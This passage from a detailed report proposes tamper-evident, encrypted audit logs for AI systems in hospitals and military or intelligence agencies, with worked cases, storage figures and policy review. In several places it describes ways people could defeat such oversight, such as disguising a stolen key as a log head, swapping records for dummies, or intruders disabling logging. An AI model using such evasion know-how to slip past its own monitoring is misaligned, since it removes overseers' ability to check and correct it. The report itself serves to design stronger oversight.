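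4. It saves both to disk and issues a numbered receipt before releasing the draft to the clinician.
5. Every hour, the hospital signs a log head with ML-DSA, and at least four of five outside witnesses countersign it.
6. The model's supplier sends its own signed, salted commitment for the call to an independent log. Each day it also proves which model answered 120 randomly chosen calls.

The full records, wrapped key shares and evidence items take up roughly 125 gigabytes a year, or up to 212 if the hospital pads each record to hide its length. Noori and colleagues expect a hospital to need gigabytes or even terabytes a day for MedLog, but their estimate covers all its AI systems and may include data much larger than text.

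They also recommend that logging never delay an alert or a model's answer, which conflicts with step 4. The conflict hardly matters for visit notes, since clinicians would not notice the delay. The hospital should send an alarm that a patient's heart is failing even if the log entry has not been saved, and mark the gap if saving fails.

The design leaves out blockchains, because the hospital and its regulator can agree on witnesses. It also leaves out homomorphic encryption, which Khalique, Javed and Crowley (2026), in *A Structured Knowledge Model Linking Healthcare Privacy Risks to Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, rate as very high in cost and describe as largely limited to pilots in healthcare. They rate zero-knowledge proofs as costly and less mature, which is a reason to use them on a sample. They rate trusted hardware as less costly and more mature than zero-knowledge proofs, so attestation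 could replace the daily proofs if the model runs in an independent company's data centre. These ratings summarise other research and do not come from measurements in hospitals.

Nobody has tested all these parts together. The hospital should introduce them in stages, starting with the gateway and the witnesses, because it can't later recover a call it never recorded or prove the age of a log head nobody else saw.

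### One disputed recommendation

Suppose that at 10:20 on 10 March 2026, the assistant drafts a note for a patient with tiredness and mild anaemia, suggesting another blood test in six weeks. The clinician signs the note unchanged. In November, doctors at the same hospital diagnose the patient with bowel cancer.

The patient complains that a laboratory report issued on the morning of the visit showed a sharp fall in iron, which called for an urgent referral. The hospital replies that the assistant took the report into account. The clinician doesn't remember seeing it.

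An auditor from the regulator logs a request to open the entry, citing the complaint number and the legal authority. Three key holders check that the request is in the log and send their shares. The auditor decrypts the record and uses its salts to recompute the commitments, which match those in the evidence item.

An inclusion proof then connects the evidence item to the log head that witnesses signed at 11:00 that day. If the log began in January, it had about 820,000 entries by then, so the proof needs at most 20 hashes. The hospital can't have changed the entry since 11:00. It could have changed the entry in the 40 minutes before that, but the supplier's commitment, sent at 10:20, also matches the prompt and the draft.

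The record shows that the assistant retrieved a laboratory report from January and nothing newer. According to its own system, the laboratory issued the March report at 08:50. The assistant therefore never received the March report, and the hospital's reply was wrong.

The supplier still has the old weights and uses them to prove that the approved model wrote the draft from the logged input. The fault was therefore in the document-retrieval software, which the hospital had configured.

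The patient's lawyer suspects that someone deleted an earlier draft that mentioned the iron result. The auditor compares the log with the gateway's count and the supplier's commitments for that session. All three show a single call. To produce a hidden draft, someone would have had to bypass the gateway and either get the supplier's help or use a different model.

MedLog lets hospitals link an entry to the electronic record system's own audit trail. In this case, the trail shows that the clinician had the draft open for 11 seconds before signing. This suggests a hasty review, but the clinician may have read the patient's file beforehand. The log also can't show whether a referral in March would have changed the course of the disease.

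The auditor can now look for other patients with the same problem. A rule check on encrypted fields could compare the date of each retrieved report with the date of the newest one available. If it flagged 190 calls this year, the key holders could decrypt those entries, and the hospital could contact the patients.

If the hospital had recorded only the model's name and its output, the auditor would have known that the assistant suggested six weeks but not why.

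### Outcomes that arrive months later

The cancer diagnosis came eight months after the assistant's suggestion. A hospital that kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted the entry in September, before the diagnosis. Part 11's rule suits this purpose better because it requires an audit trail to be kept at least as long as the record it covers. The hospital could likewise keep each log entry and its key for as long as it keeps the patient's notes.

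When the diagnosis arrives, the hospital can't write it into the March entry without breaking the commitments, so it has to add a new entry that refers to the old one. If the log uses pseudonyms that change every month, an auditor can't use them to tell that the two entries concern the same patient. The new entry should therefore include the number of the March entry in its encrypted part, where only the key holders can read it.

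A link between two entries does not show that one event caused the other. In Bern, the probability of a lactate test, which measures a sign of circulatory failure, was 74% in the four hours after an alarm and 60% in comparable periods without one. Doctors may have ordered tests because of the alarms, or they may have noticed the same deterioration independently. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong the evidence for each link is. A doctor's statement that the assistant's advice delayed a referral would be stronger evidence than two entries with close dates.

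The hospital could also make its assistant look better by recording good outcomes promptly and bad ones late or never. Noori and colleagues warn more generally that hospitals might reduce the harm they record by changing what they log. To prevent this, the hospital and the regulator could agree in advance on a random 1% of calls, about 44,000 a year, and require an outcome entry for each after six weeks and again after a year. The hospital could enter "unknown", but an auditor could count how often it did so.

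In some of those unknown cases, the hospital would truly not know what happened to the patient, who may have moved or gone to another hospital. Tracing these patients requires hospitals to match records with each other, and this is where the lack of a working system for exchanging data privately is most harmful. The worst errors may be the most likely to be missed, because patients who lose confidence in a hospital have a reason to go elsewhere.

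### Emergencies

HIPAA requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining health information in an emergency. A log that opens only when three key holders agree, at least two of them outside the hospital, can't be relied on for this, because the key holders may not be available at night. So nothing that a doctor might need for treatment should exist only in the log. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping outputs that inform care in the patient's ordinary record, with a pointer from the log.

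The ordinary record should have an emergency override that gives a doctor immediate access and prompts them for a reason. Each use of the override creates its own log entry, which someone outside the doctor's department reviews within a few days. A staff member could invent an emergency to look up a neighbour, so the reviewer has to check whether the patient was in the hospital at the time.

If the assistant starts suggesting dangerous doses on a Saturday night, the hospital can switch it off without reading the log, but the safety team needs the affected entries within the hour to identify the patients at risk. The key holders should therefore have staff on call. A notary's office and a patients' organisation may find that difficult, which is a reason to choose at least three holders that already work around the clock.

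### Patients who want to see their entries

Under HIPAA, US patients have a right to see their "designated record set", which covers medical and billing records and other records used to make decisions about them. Noori and colleagues point out that a log made of pointers can stay outside that set. This reduces the hospital's legal burden, but it could leave the patient in the dispute with no right under HIPAA to see the entry that showed what went wrong. They also suggest that patients could receive their MedLog records along with other health data they download. A hospital could promise this voluntarily. In the EU, the GDPR gives people a general right to a copy of their personal data, whichever system holds it.

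Because each field has its own salt, the hospital can show a patient the model, the draft and the signed note without revealing the clinician's name. The patient can check the revealed fields against the log head without trusting the hospital. For routine requests, the key holders could approve a standing rule that lets patients open their own entries without waiting for three key holders to respond.

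Easy access to the log can also put patients at risk. An abusive partner who knows a patient's password could see that the assistant had drafted a note about injuries at home. Hospitals already restrict such notes in their patient portals, and the log would need the same restrictions. A gap in the numbering would reveal that something was being withheld, so the patient's view should not show the log's consecutive entry numbers. An independent reviewer would then have to check that the hospital hid only what the rules allowed.

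### Rare conditions

Removing names protects a patient with a common illness much better than one with a rare disease. If a hospital has 200,000 patients and a disease affects one person in 50,000, about four of those patients will have it. Someone who also learns a patient's sex and approximate age may be able to identify that patient.

The Vietnamese trial had 14 male patients and one female patient, so any result reported separately for women would have described one person.

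Khalique and colleagues note that differential privacy can make results less useful for small groups and rare diseases. The noise described earlier, which shifts a count by two on average, would make a count of four nearly meaningless. If 50 similar hospitals used multi-party computation to add up their counts and applied the noise once to the total, the typical error would be two in about 200 patients, or 1%.

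Hiding small groups can also hide the model's faults. The evening appointments in New York were 0.07% of all records. The same share of the invented hospital's calls would be about nine a day, and a privacy rule that merged them with the daytime calls would hide the error. An auditor who suspects a fault in a small group should therefore open the individual entries, under the key holders' supervision, because statistics on the group would be either too noisy or too revealing.

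### Small hospitals

Recording the entries takes little equipment. One laptop ran the tetanus model in Ho Chi Minh City, and a single virtual machine with consumer-grade hardware ran the language model in San Diego. For places with few resources, Noori and colleagues propose a minimal version of MedLog that records only the header, the model and the output. The software can store records on the device and send them when a connection is available.

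The minimal version of the log would show when a faulty model gave advice. But it leaves out the target field, so a clinic would have to match the times against its appointment list to find the patients. The patient's identifier should therefore be the first field to add. Even then, the log would not have revealed the missing laboratory report. A small hospital with little storage could keep the full inputs for follow-up suggestions and other risky outputs, and only the minimal fields and the patient's identifier for the rest.

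A small clinic would find it harder to organise witnesses, key holders and supplier's proofs alone. A regional service could run one log for many clinics and store only encrypted records. This would also improve privacy. A clinic with 60 calls a day would log perhaps six an hour, so outsiders who saw its log could match entries to appointments. In a log shared by 200 such clinics, those six would be among more than a thousand. The service would have to encrypt the clinic's name in each record, and all the clinics would depend on the service staying online.

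The main shortage is likely to be of staff to review the logs. HIPAA requires providers to examine logs as well as keep them, and a clinic with one part-time privacy officer can't examine thousands of entries a month. Automated checks can reduce the number of entries to review, but someone still has to decide whether a flagged entry matters and phone the patient if it does.

### What a clinical auditor has to read

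Commitments and rule checks can establish that a clinician dismissed an alert, but not whether that was a mistake. For one patient in the Vietnamese trial, the study clinician confirmed eight alerts. Five of the alerts the clinician dismissed or doubted came in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage of tetanus. The researchers found that the recorded pulse waves for these five looked more like those for the confirmed alerts than like those for the 20 false alarms. An auditor who saw only the word "dismissed" would have counted all 25 as false.

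Checking a model's consistency is a poor substitute for this kind of review. In San Diego, the language model answered each question several times, and its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, which notes usually state outright, but 86.4% on signs of infection, which require interpretation. An auditor can use low scores to decide where to look, but high scores are less informative because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

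Auditors sometimes need information from outside the log to explain an error. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care. In March 2023 its laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test, and the results gradually shifted. Clalit detected the change through monitoring in the middle of that year. Even if every log entry from those months had been authentic and complete, an auditor would have needed to know about the new kit to explain the shift. The effect on patients' risk scores would have been small.

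Clinicians have to read some entries in full, including ones that no rule has flagged. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen drafts and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. At ten minutes per draft, this takes 50 hours. A large hospital can spare that time several times a year, but a small clinic cannot. The reviewers should come from another region, so that they are less likely to know the patients or staff. This may not help with a rare disease, because the few specialists qualified to judge the advice may already treat many of the country's patients with that disease.

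## Use in defence

An intelligence agency can show its model's summaries to very few outsiders, whereas a hospital can ask clinicians from another region to read its assistant's drafts. Many of the people allowed to read the summaries work for the agency being audited. No armed force or intelligence agency appears to have publicly described using a verifiable encrypted log for its AI systems, though a secret one could exist. The arrangements below are proposals or adaptations of parts tested elsewhere.

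### What a classified network changes

Governments classify information by level, such as Secret or Top Secret. They also divide the most sensitive material into compartments, each open only to people on a list. An inspector with a Top Secret clearance may therefore not be allowed to read most of the reports used to write a summary, and anyone reading a summary that draws on two compartments must be cleared for both.

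The agency can enforce this rule through its keys. If a summary draws on two compartments, the agency splits the entry key into two random-looking parts and gives one to each compartment's key holders. Both parts are needed to open the entry. Suppose the agency logs 2,000 summaries a day, and the inspector is cleared for the compartments behind 1,800 of them. The inspector can open a sample of those, but needs a second inspector or zero-knowledge proofs to check the other 200. The agency also has to encrypt the compartments' names, because a compartment's existence may be secret.

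A foreign intelligence service has more reason to steal this log than a criminal has to steal a hospital's. The summaries contain secrets, and the analysts' questions show what the agency doesn't know. Even if the service can't read the log, it could infer from a burst of entries that an operation is close.

### A log that grows at a constant rate

The agency can hide its workload by adding exactly one entry every five seconds, day and night:

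1. Before an analyst sees a summary, the software saves the full record on a disk inside the secure network and puts a copy in a queue.
2. Every five seconds, it takes the next record from the queue, pads it to 64 kilobytes, encrypts it and adds it to the log.
3. If the queue is empty, it adds a dummy made of random bytes, with salted commitments like those of a real entry.
4. Each entry also has a hidden marker, which is 1 for a real record and 0 for a dummy.

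The table assumes that real records average 20 kilobytes.

| | Real entries only | One entry every five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Entries a day | 2,000 | 17,280 |
| Size of each record | 20 kilobytes on average | 64 kilobytes |
| Storage per day | 40 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| Storage per year | 15 gigabytes | 404 gigabytes |

The log always grows by 720 entries an hour, so witnesses learn nothing from its length. This constant rate takes about 28 times as much storage, but a year's log still fits on one ordinary disk.

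The fixed rate also limits how quickly the log can record a surge in requests. If analysts requested 900 summaries an hour for two hours, 360 records would pile up in the queue, and the software would need about 34 minutes to clear them once demand returned to its usual 80 or so an hour. Analysts would not notice the backlog, because their summaries don't wait for the queue. But until a record leaves the queue, the agency could alter it without contradicting the log. The agency can't speed up the log during a crisis, because the change would itself signal unusual activity.

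The agency could hide an awkward record by replacing it with a dummy entry of random bytes. To prevent this, it can put each entry's marker, 1 for real or 0 for dummy, in a Pedersen commitment. The inspector multiplies the day's 17,280 commitments to get a commitment to the sum of the markers, and the agency opens only that total. If the total is 1,990 and an independent gateway counted 2,000 calls, ten entries are missing. The agency must also prove that every marker is 0 or 1, or it could hide the ten missing entries by giving one dummy a marker of 10. It could still mark a dummy as real, and the inspector would discover this only by opening that entry.

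### Getting a log head out

Witnesses outside the agency need the log heads, but classified networks may have no outgoing connection. Some have one-way links that let data in but not out. If staff are allowed to release a document, a reviewer first reads it to check for secrets.

A log head is a hash that looks like 32 random bytes, the same size as an AES-256 key, so nobody can tell the two apart by reading them. An insider could send out a key disguised as a log head, and an accomplice could use it to unlock files they had already copied. The agency can prevent this by having a second machine, run by a different team, rebuild the head from the evidence items and release it only if the two match. An insider could still leak a few chosen bytes by trying different salts until the head started with them, but each extra byte would take 256 times as many attempts.

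A 32-byte hash is 64 characters in hexadecimal, so an officer can transfer it without a cable by copying it onto paper, carrying it out and typing it into another computer. An office outside the network can then sign it, which avoids moving a large post-quantum signature across the boundary.

Releasing one log head a day outside the network is probably enough if cleared witnesses work inside it. An inspector general's office and a second agency could each run a witness machine there and countersign the log head every hour. The agency keeping the log would then need their help to rewrite the same day's entries, and it could not rewrite the previous day's without contradicting the head already released.

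### Devices that are offline or captured

A drone over enemy territory may have no connection to any witness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes a legal register of autonomous systems and describes how it could work for a drone that loses its connection. Before launch, the drone receives its mission rules in a form that software can check. It tests each manoeuvre against these rules, with or without a connection, and returns signed records of its decisions when it reconnects. The paper's example is a fictional search-and-rescue flight in the mountains, where the connection is likely to fail.

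The drone should encrypt its records with a public key and the private key should stay at headquarters, so that a captor can't read what the drone has already logged. Destroying old signing keys, as in forward-secure logging, would also stop a captor from altering those records. The captor could still add false records, so headquarters needs to log the time of its last trusted contact with the drone and treat anything the drone signs later as suspect. Blycha and colleagues also propose cancelling the captured drone's credentials so that friendly systems reject it.

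If the drone is destroyed, its records are lost. The drone could limit the damage by adding its latest 32-byte head to each routine position report. The heads would not recover any records, but they would show how far the log had got and prevent headquarters from inventing a different one. A drone that keeps radio silence can't send them, so an inspector would have to rely on records made elsewhere, such as the launch order, radar tracks and the operator's own log, and should look closely at units that lose unusually many recorders.

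### A store that becomes a target

Collecting every prompt in one place gives attackers a single target. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, which holds tactical, personnel and logistics data. People familiar with the matter said that staff had discovered the intrusion during an upgrade within about the previous month (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026).

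According to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), the intruders had entered Cloud One earlier in the year and reached its control plane, the layer from which administrators manage servers, storage and accounts. The Associated Press reported that the breach did not compromise any classified or mission-critical systems. It is still unclear who was responsible and what they read, and the Air Force has declined to discuss it. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief who has criticised the service since resigning in 2021, said it "had no way to even track the incident properly".

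No report has connected the breach to AI logs, but it shows the kind of attack their storage has to withstand. An intruder who controls the control plane can often switch off logging or delete stored files, however well the files are encrypted. The agency should therefore keep a second copy under different administrators and hold the decryption keys separately from both copies. Witnesses who expect a new entry every five seconds would notice within moments if the log stopped, but not if an intruder only copied the encrypted records.

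### What current policy requires

Military policies emphasise naming a responsible person more than protecting the record of what happened. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI. The traceability principle covers auditable methods, data sources and documentation, which concern how engineers build a system more than what it does each day. The directive is about weapons, so it would not cover the agency's summariser.

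On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September. In November, Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence that the department had met it.

Under the White House's National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for keeping AI use within civil-liberties and privacy law, but the memorandum does not mention logs or audit trails. It also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules an auditor would check are secret. EPIC, a US privacy group, calls the memorandum's language on rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

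Congress has considered more specific duties. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate Senate bill, published on govinfo, would also require records of what human operators did, detailed enough for a review after an engagement.

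The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software that only advises people. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated bill on 8 December. These duties will bind the Pentagon only if the version that becomes law includes them.

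Britain's main policy is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles, which require people to be clearly responsible for an AI system and able to understand its outputs. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee this within the ministry's main branches.

Australia's 2025 policy settings come closer to describing a log. Blycha and colleagues summarise them as requiring an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI, and nobody can transfer that accountability to a machine. Officers must document every delegation of authority and every handover. The link between an AI system's inputs and outputs must also be traceable.

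A department could satisfy duties like these with a database that its own staff can edit. Blycha and colleagues' register would go further by naming the Accountable Officer for each system and making every handover a signed amendment. For each decision it controls, it would also record the version of the rules, the result and a hash of the input. An inquiry could then establish who was responsible at a given time and under which orders. The hash would need a salt, because target coordinates are easy to guess. The proposal has not had a field trial, and it defers lethal weapons to a later paper.

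### Commanders and inspectors

Honest commanders have good reason to want such a log because, after a strike that kills civilians, it could show that they acted on what the system displayed at the time. But a commander who gave an unlawful order has reason not to want one, and may control the unit that stores the records.

Inspectors general are more independent and already have staff with clearances. But US law lets the secretary of defense stop one of their audits to protect sensitive operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general must then inform Congress. A witness machine in the inspector general's office would preserve the evidence during such a block, because the department could not rewrite log entries undetected even while the inspector general was unable to open them.

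Staff shortages may be a bigger obstacle than the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its weapons-testing office by two-thirds. Automated checks could help a small office choose which log entries to open, but someone with the right clearance would still have to read them.

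### Notice to legislators within 72 hours

Legislators could demand records that a department would be reluctant to show its own inspectors. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) proposes that a government notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive cyber system that can act without human approval of each attack and could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was in command and assessed proportionality.

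Malik and colleagues compared the bodies in six democracies that might receive such a notice. Five can legally get access to classified material, but most of those can't examine an ongoing operation.

| Country | Main obstacle to a notice about a current operation |
|---|---|
| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
| Britain | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over |
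| France | The law withholds current operations and the instructions given for them |
| Germany | The body oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | The committee has no legal right to classified briefings |
| United States | The intelligence committees learn of covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules |

They conclude that at most one body, the pair of US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for covert action. They classified the laws themselves and checked the result with three separate runs of a language model, which also gave exactly one such body. This is weaker support than an independent reading by specialist lawyers.

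US rules for reporting military operations to Congress are uneven. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of a mission to kill or capture a particular person, but it reports cyber operations in a briefing every three months. A quarterly briefing need not identify individual decisions to deploy an autonomous system.

Malik and colleagues base their proposed reform on Canada, where a minister can block the review of a current operation but has to give reasons, and the block ends with the operation. They would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start. A government that refused to hand it over could instead give the committee the latest log head and a salted commitment to the record. The committee would learn nothing about the operation, but when the block ended it could check that officials had not changed the record in the intervening months.

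A government could avoid the duty to give notice by never making the internal finding that triggers it, so Malik and colleagues tie the notice to the authorisation instead. A gateway that blocked a system from being activated without a logged authorisation would make the duty harder to evade, provided that the system could not be activated any other way.

### What suppliers may see

The company that supplies a model knows best how the model fails, but may have no right to see how the armed forces use it. No contract published in 2026 appears to give an AI company a general right to the Pentagon's usage records. OpenAI says its agreement, mentioned at the start, provides for cleared engineers and safety researchers. Whether they can keep records or report what they see to outsiders depends on terms that are not fully public.

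Government policy is moving towards less supplier control. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without federal approval. This affects log design because, if a model's answers had to wait for a receipt from the supplier's server, the supplier could stop the model by withholding receipts. The supplier could still countersign log heads afterwards as a witness, as long as the model keeps working without the supplier's signature.

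The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with temporary exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the targets as AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier that found a prohibited use in the log might therefore lose business by reporting it, which makes suppliers unreliable as inspectors, though they can still give useful technical advice.

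Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want the state to own the logging. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If a supplier controls the records, they argue, an armed force may be unable to find out why a model refused a request or changed an answer. They would place every supplier's model behind a government-run layer that logs the model's version, prompts, rule checks, human interventions and the outcome. The armed force could then switch models and keep a continuous record.

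Wei and Shu's design is conceptual, and they report no tests. It deals well with a supplier that hides something from the state, but the organisation that uses the model would also run its log, so the design offers no protection against concealment by the state itself. Outside witnesses could correct this without giving the supplier any control over operations.

### Allies

An ally can serve as a witness without reading any entries. If the log grows at a constant rate, the ally doesn't learn the pace of operations either. A ministry would also find it harder to pressure an ally than one of its own offices. But two allies that took part in the same operation may both want to hide a mistake, so a country that wasn't involved would be a better witness.

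Joint operations raise a further problem because allies often restrict how others may use their forces and data. Blycha and colleagues propose that each country register its own systems and that allies agree on a shared, signed record of these restrictions. Each side's software would check the restrictions before its system acted. Each country could then keep its own encrypted log, and after an incident the two countries could compare only the entries that describe messages between their systems.

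### Release after 25 years

The public can't read a classified log now but might be able to later. In the United States, historically valuable classified records normally become public after 25 years unless an exemption applies. An AI log could follow the same timetable:

1. The agency publishes a log head every day, starting now.
2. Independent key holders keep shares of the decryption keys, and witnesses renew the evidence as algorithms age.
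3. After 25 years, reviewers decide which fields of each entry are still sensitive.
4. The agency releases the other fields with their salts and an inclusion proof.
5. Anyone can check that the released text is what the agency logged at the time.

At one entry every five seconds, the log would hold about 158 million entries after 25 years, and each inclusion proof would need at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes. The agency could release an analyst's question and the model's summary while withholding the name of a source. It could also open the daily total of real entries. If the total was 2,000 and the agency had released 1,700, the public would know that it was withholding 300.

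Reviewing the entries would take far more effort than proving them. At ten minutes each, a year's 730,000 summaries would require about 70 full-time reviewers. The Pentagon is already turning to AI for this kind of work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo that attributes "dysfunction" to outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information. Such a tool would need its own log, since a faulty or badly instructed model could keep embarrassing records secret for decades.

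Delayed release comes too late to stop an abuse, and usually too late to punish anyone. It would mainly deter officials, who would know when they act that they can't change what readers will eventually see. The deterrent would be weaker for anyone who expects the key holders to destroy their shares or a future government to extend the exemption.

### Proofs as a substitute for scrutiny

Cryptographic proofs could weaken oversight of secret bodies. Suppose an agency proves that the purpose logged for every use of its model last year was on a secret list, and a busy committee stops asking to read entries. The list may permit far too much, and analysts may have picked an approved purpose from a menu regardless of what they were doing. The agency could still cite a valid proof whenever anyone criticised it.

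Malik and colleagues' account of oversight strengthens this objection. They note that a written notice is easy to fabricate, and cite research that found legislators prefer to wait for complaints rather than search for problems. A monthly proof that always succeeds would suit a committee that wants to appear diligent. Malik and colleagues propose letting the committee question the officials who carried out the internal review, because it is hard for several people to keep a false story consistent. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this works in classified oversight.

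Proofs are useful because inspectors who only read a sample of entries are likely to miss rare abuses. If ten of the agency's 730,000 summaries served a prohibited purpose, an inspector who opened 300 at random would have about a 0.4% chance of finding any of them. A proof covers all 730,000, though it can detect only what the entries record. A fixed log also makes questioning officials more effective, because they can't revise the record to fit their testimony. Most of the bodies in Malik and colleagues' comparison have no access to current operations, so they would learn more from even a narrow proof than they do now.

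The objection is strongest when an agency offers proofs in exchange for less access, and a legislature should refuse that bargain. The law should first give a cleared body outside the agency the right to open any entry, including those that passed every check, to read the secret rules, and to question the people involved. That body can then use proofs to decide which entries are most worth reading.
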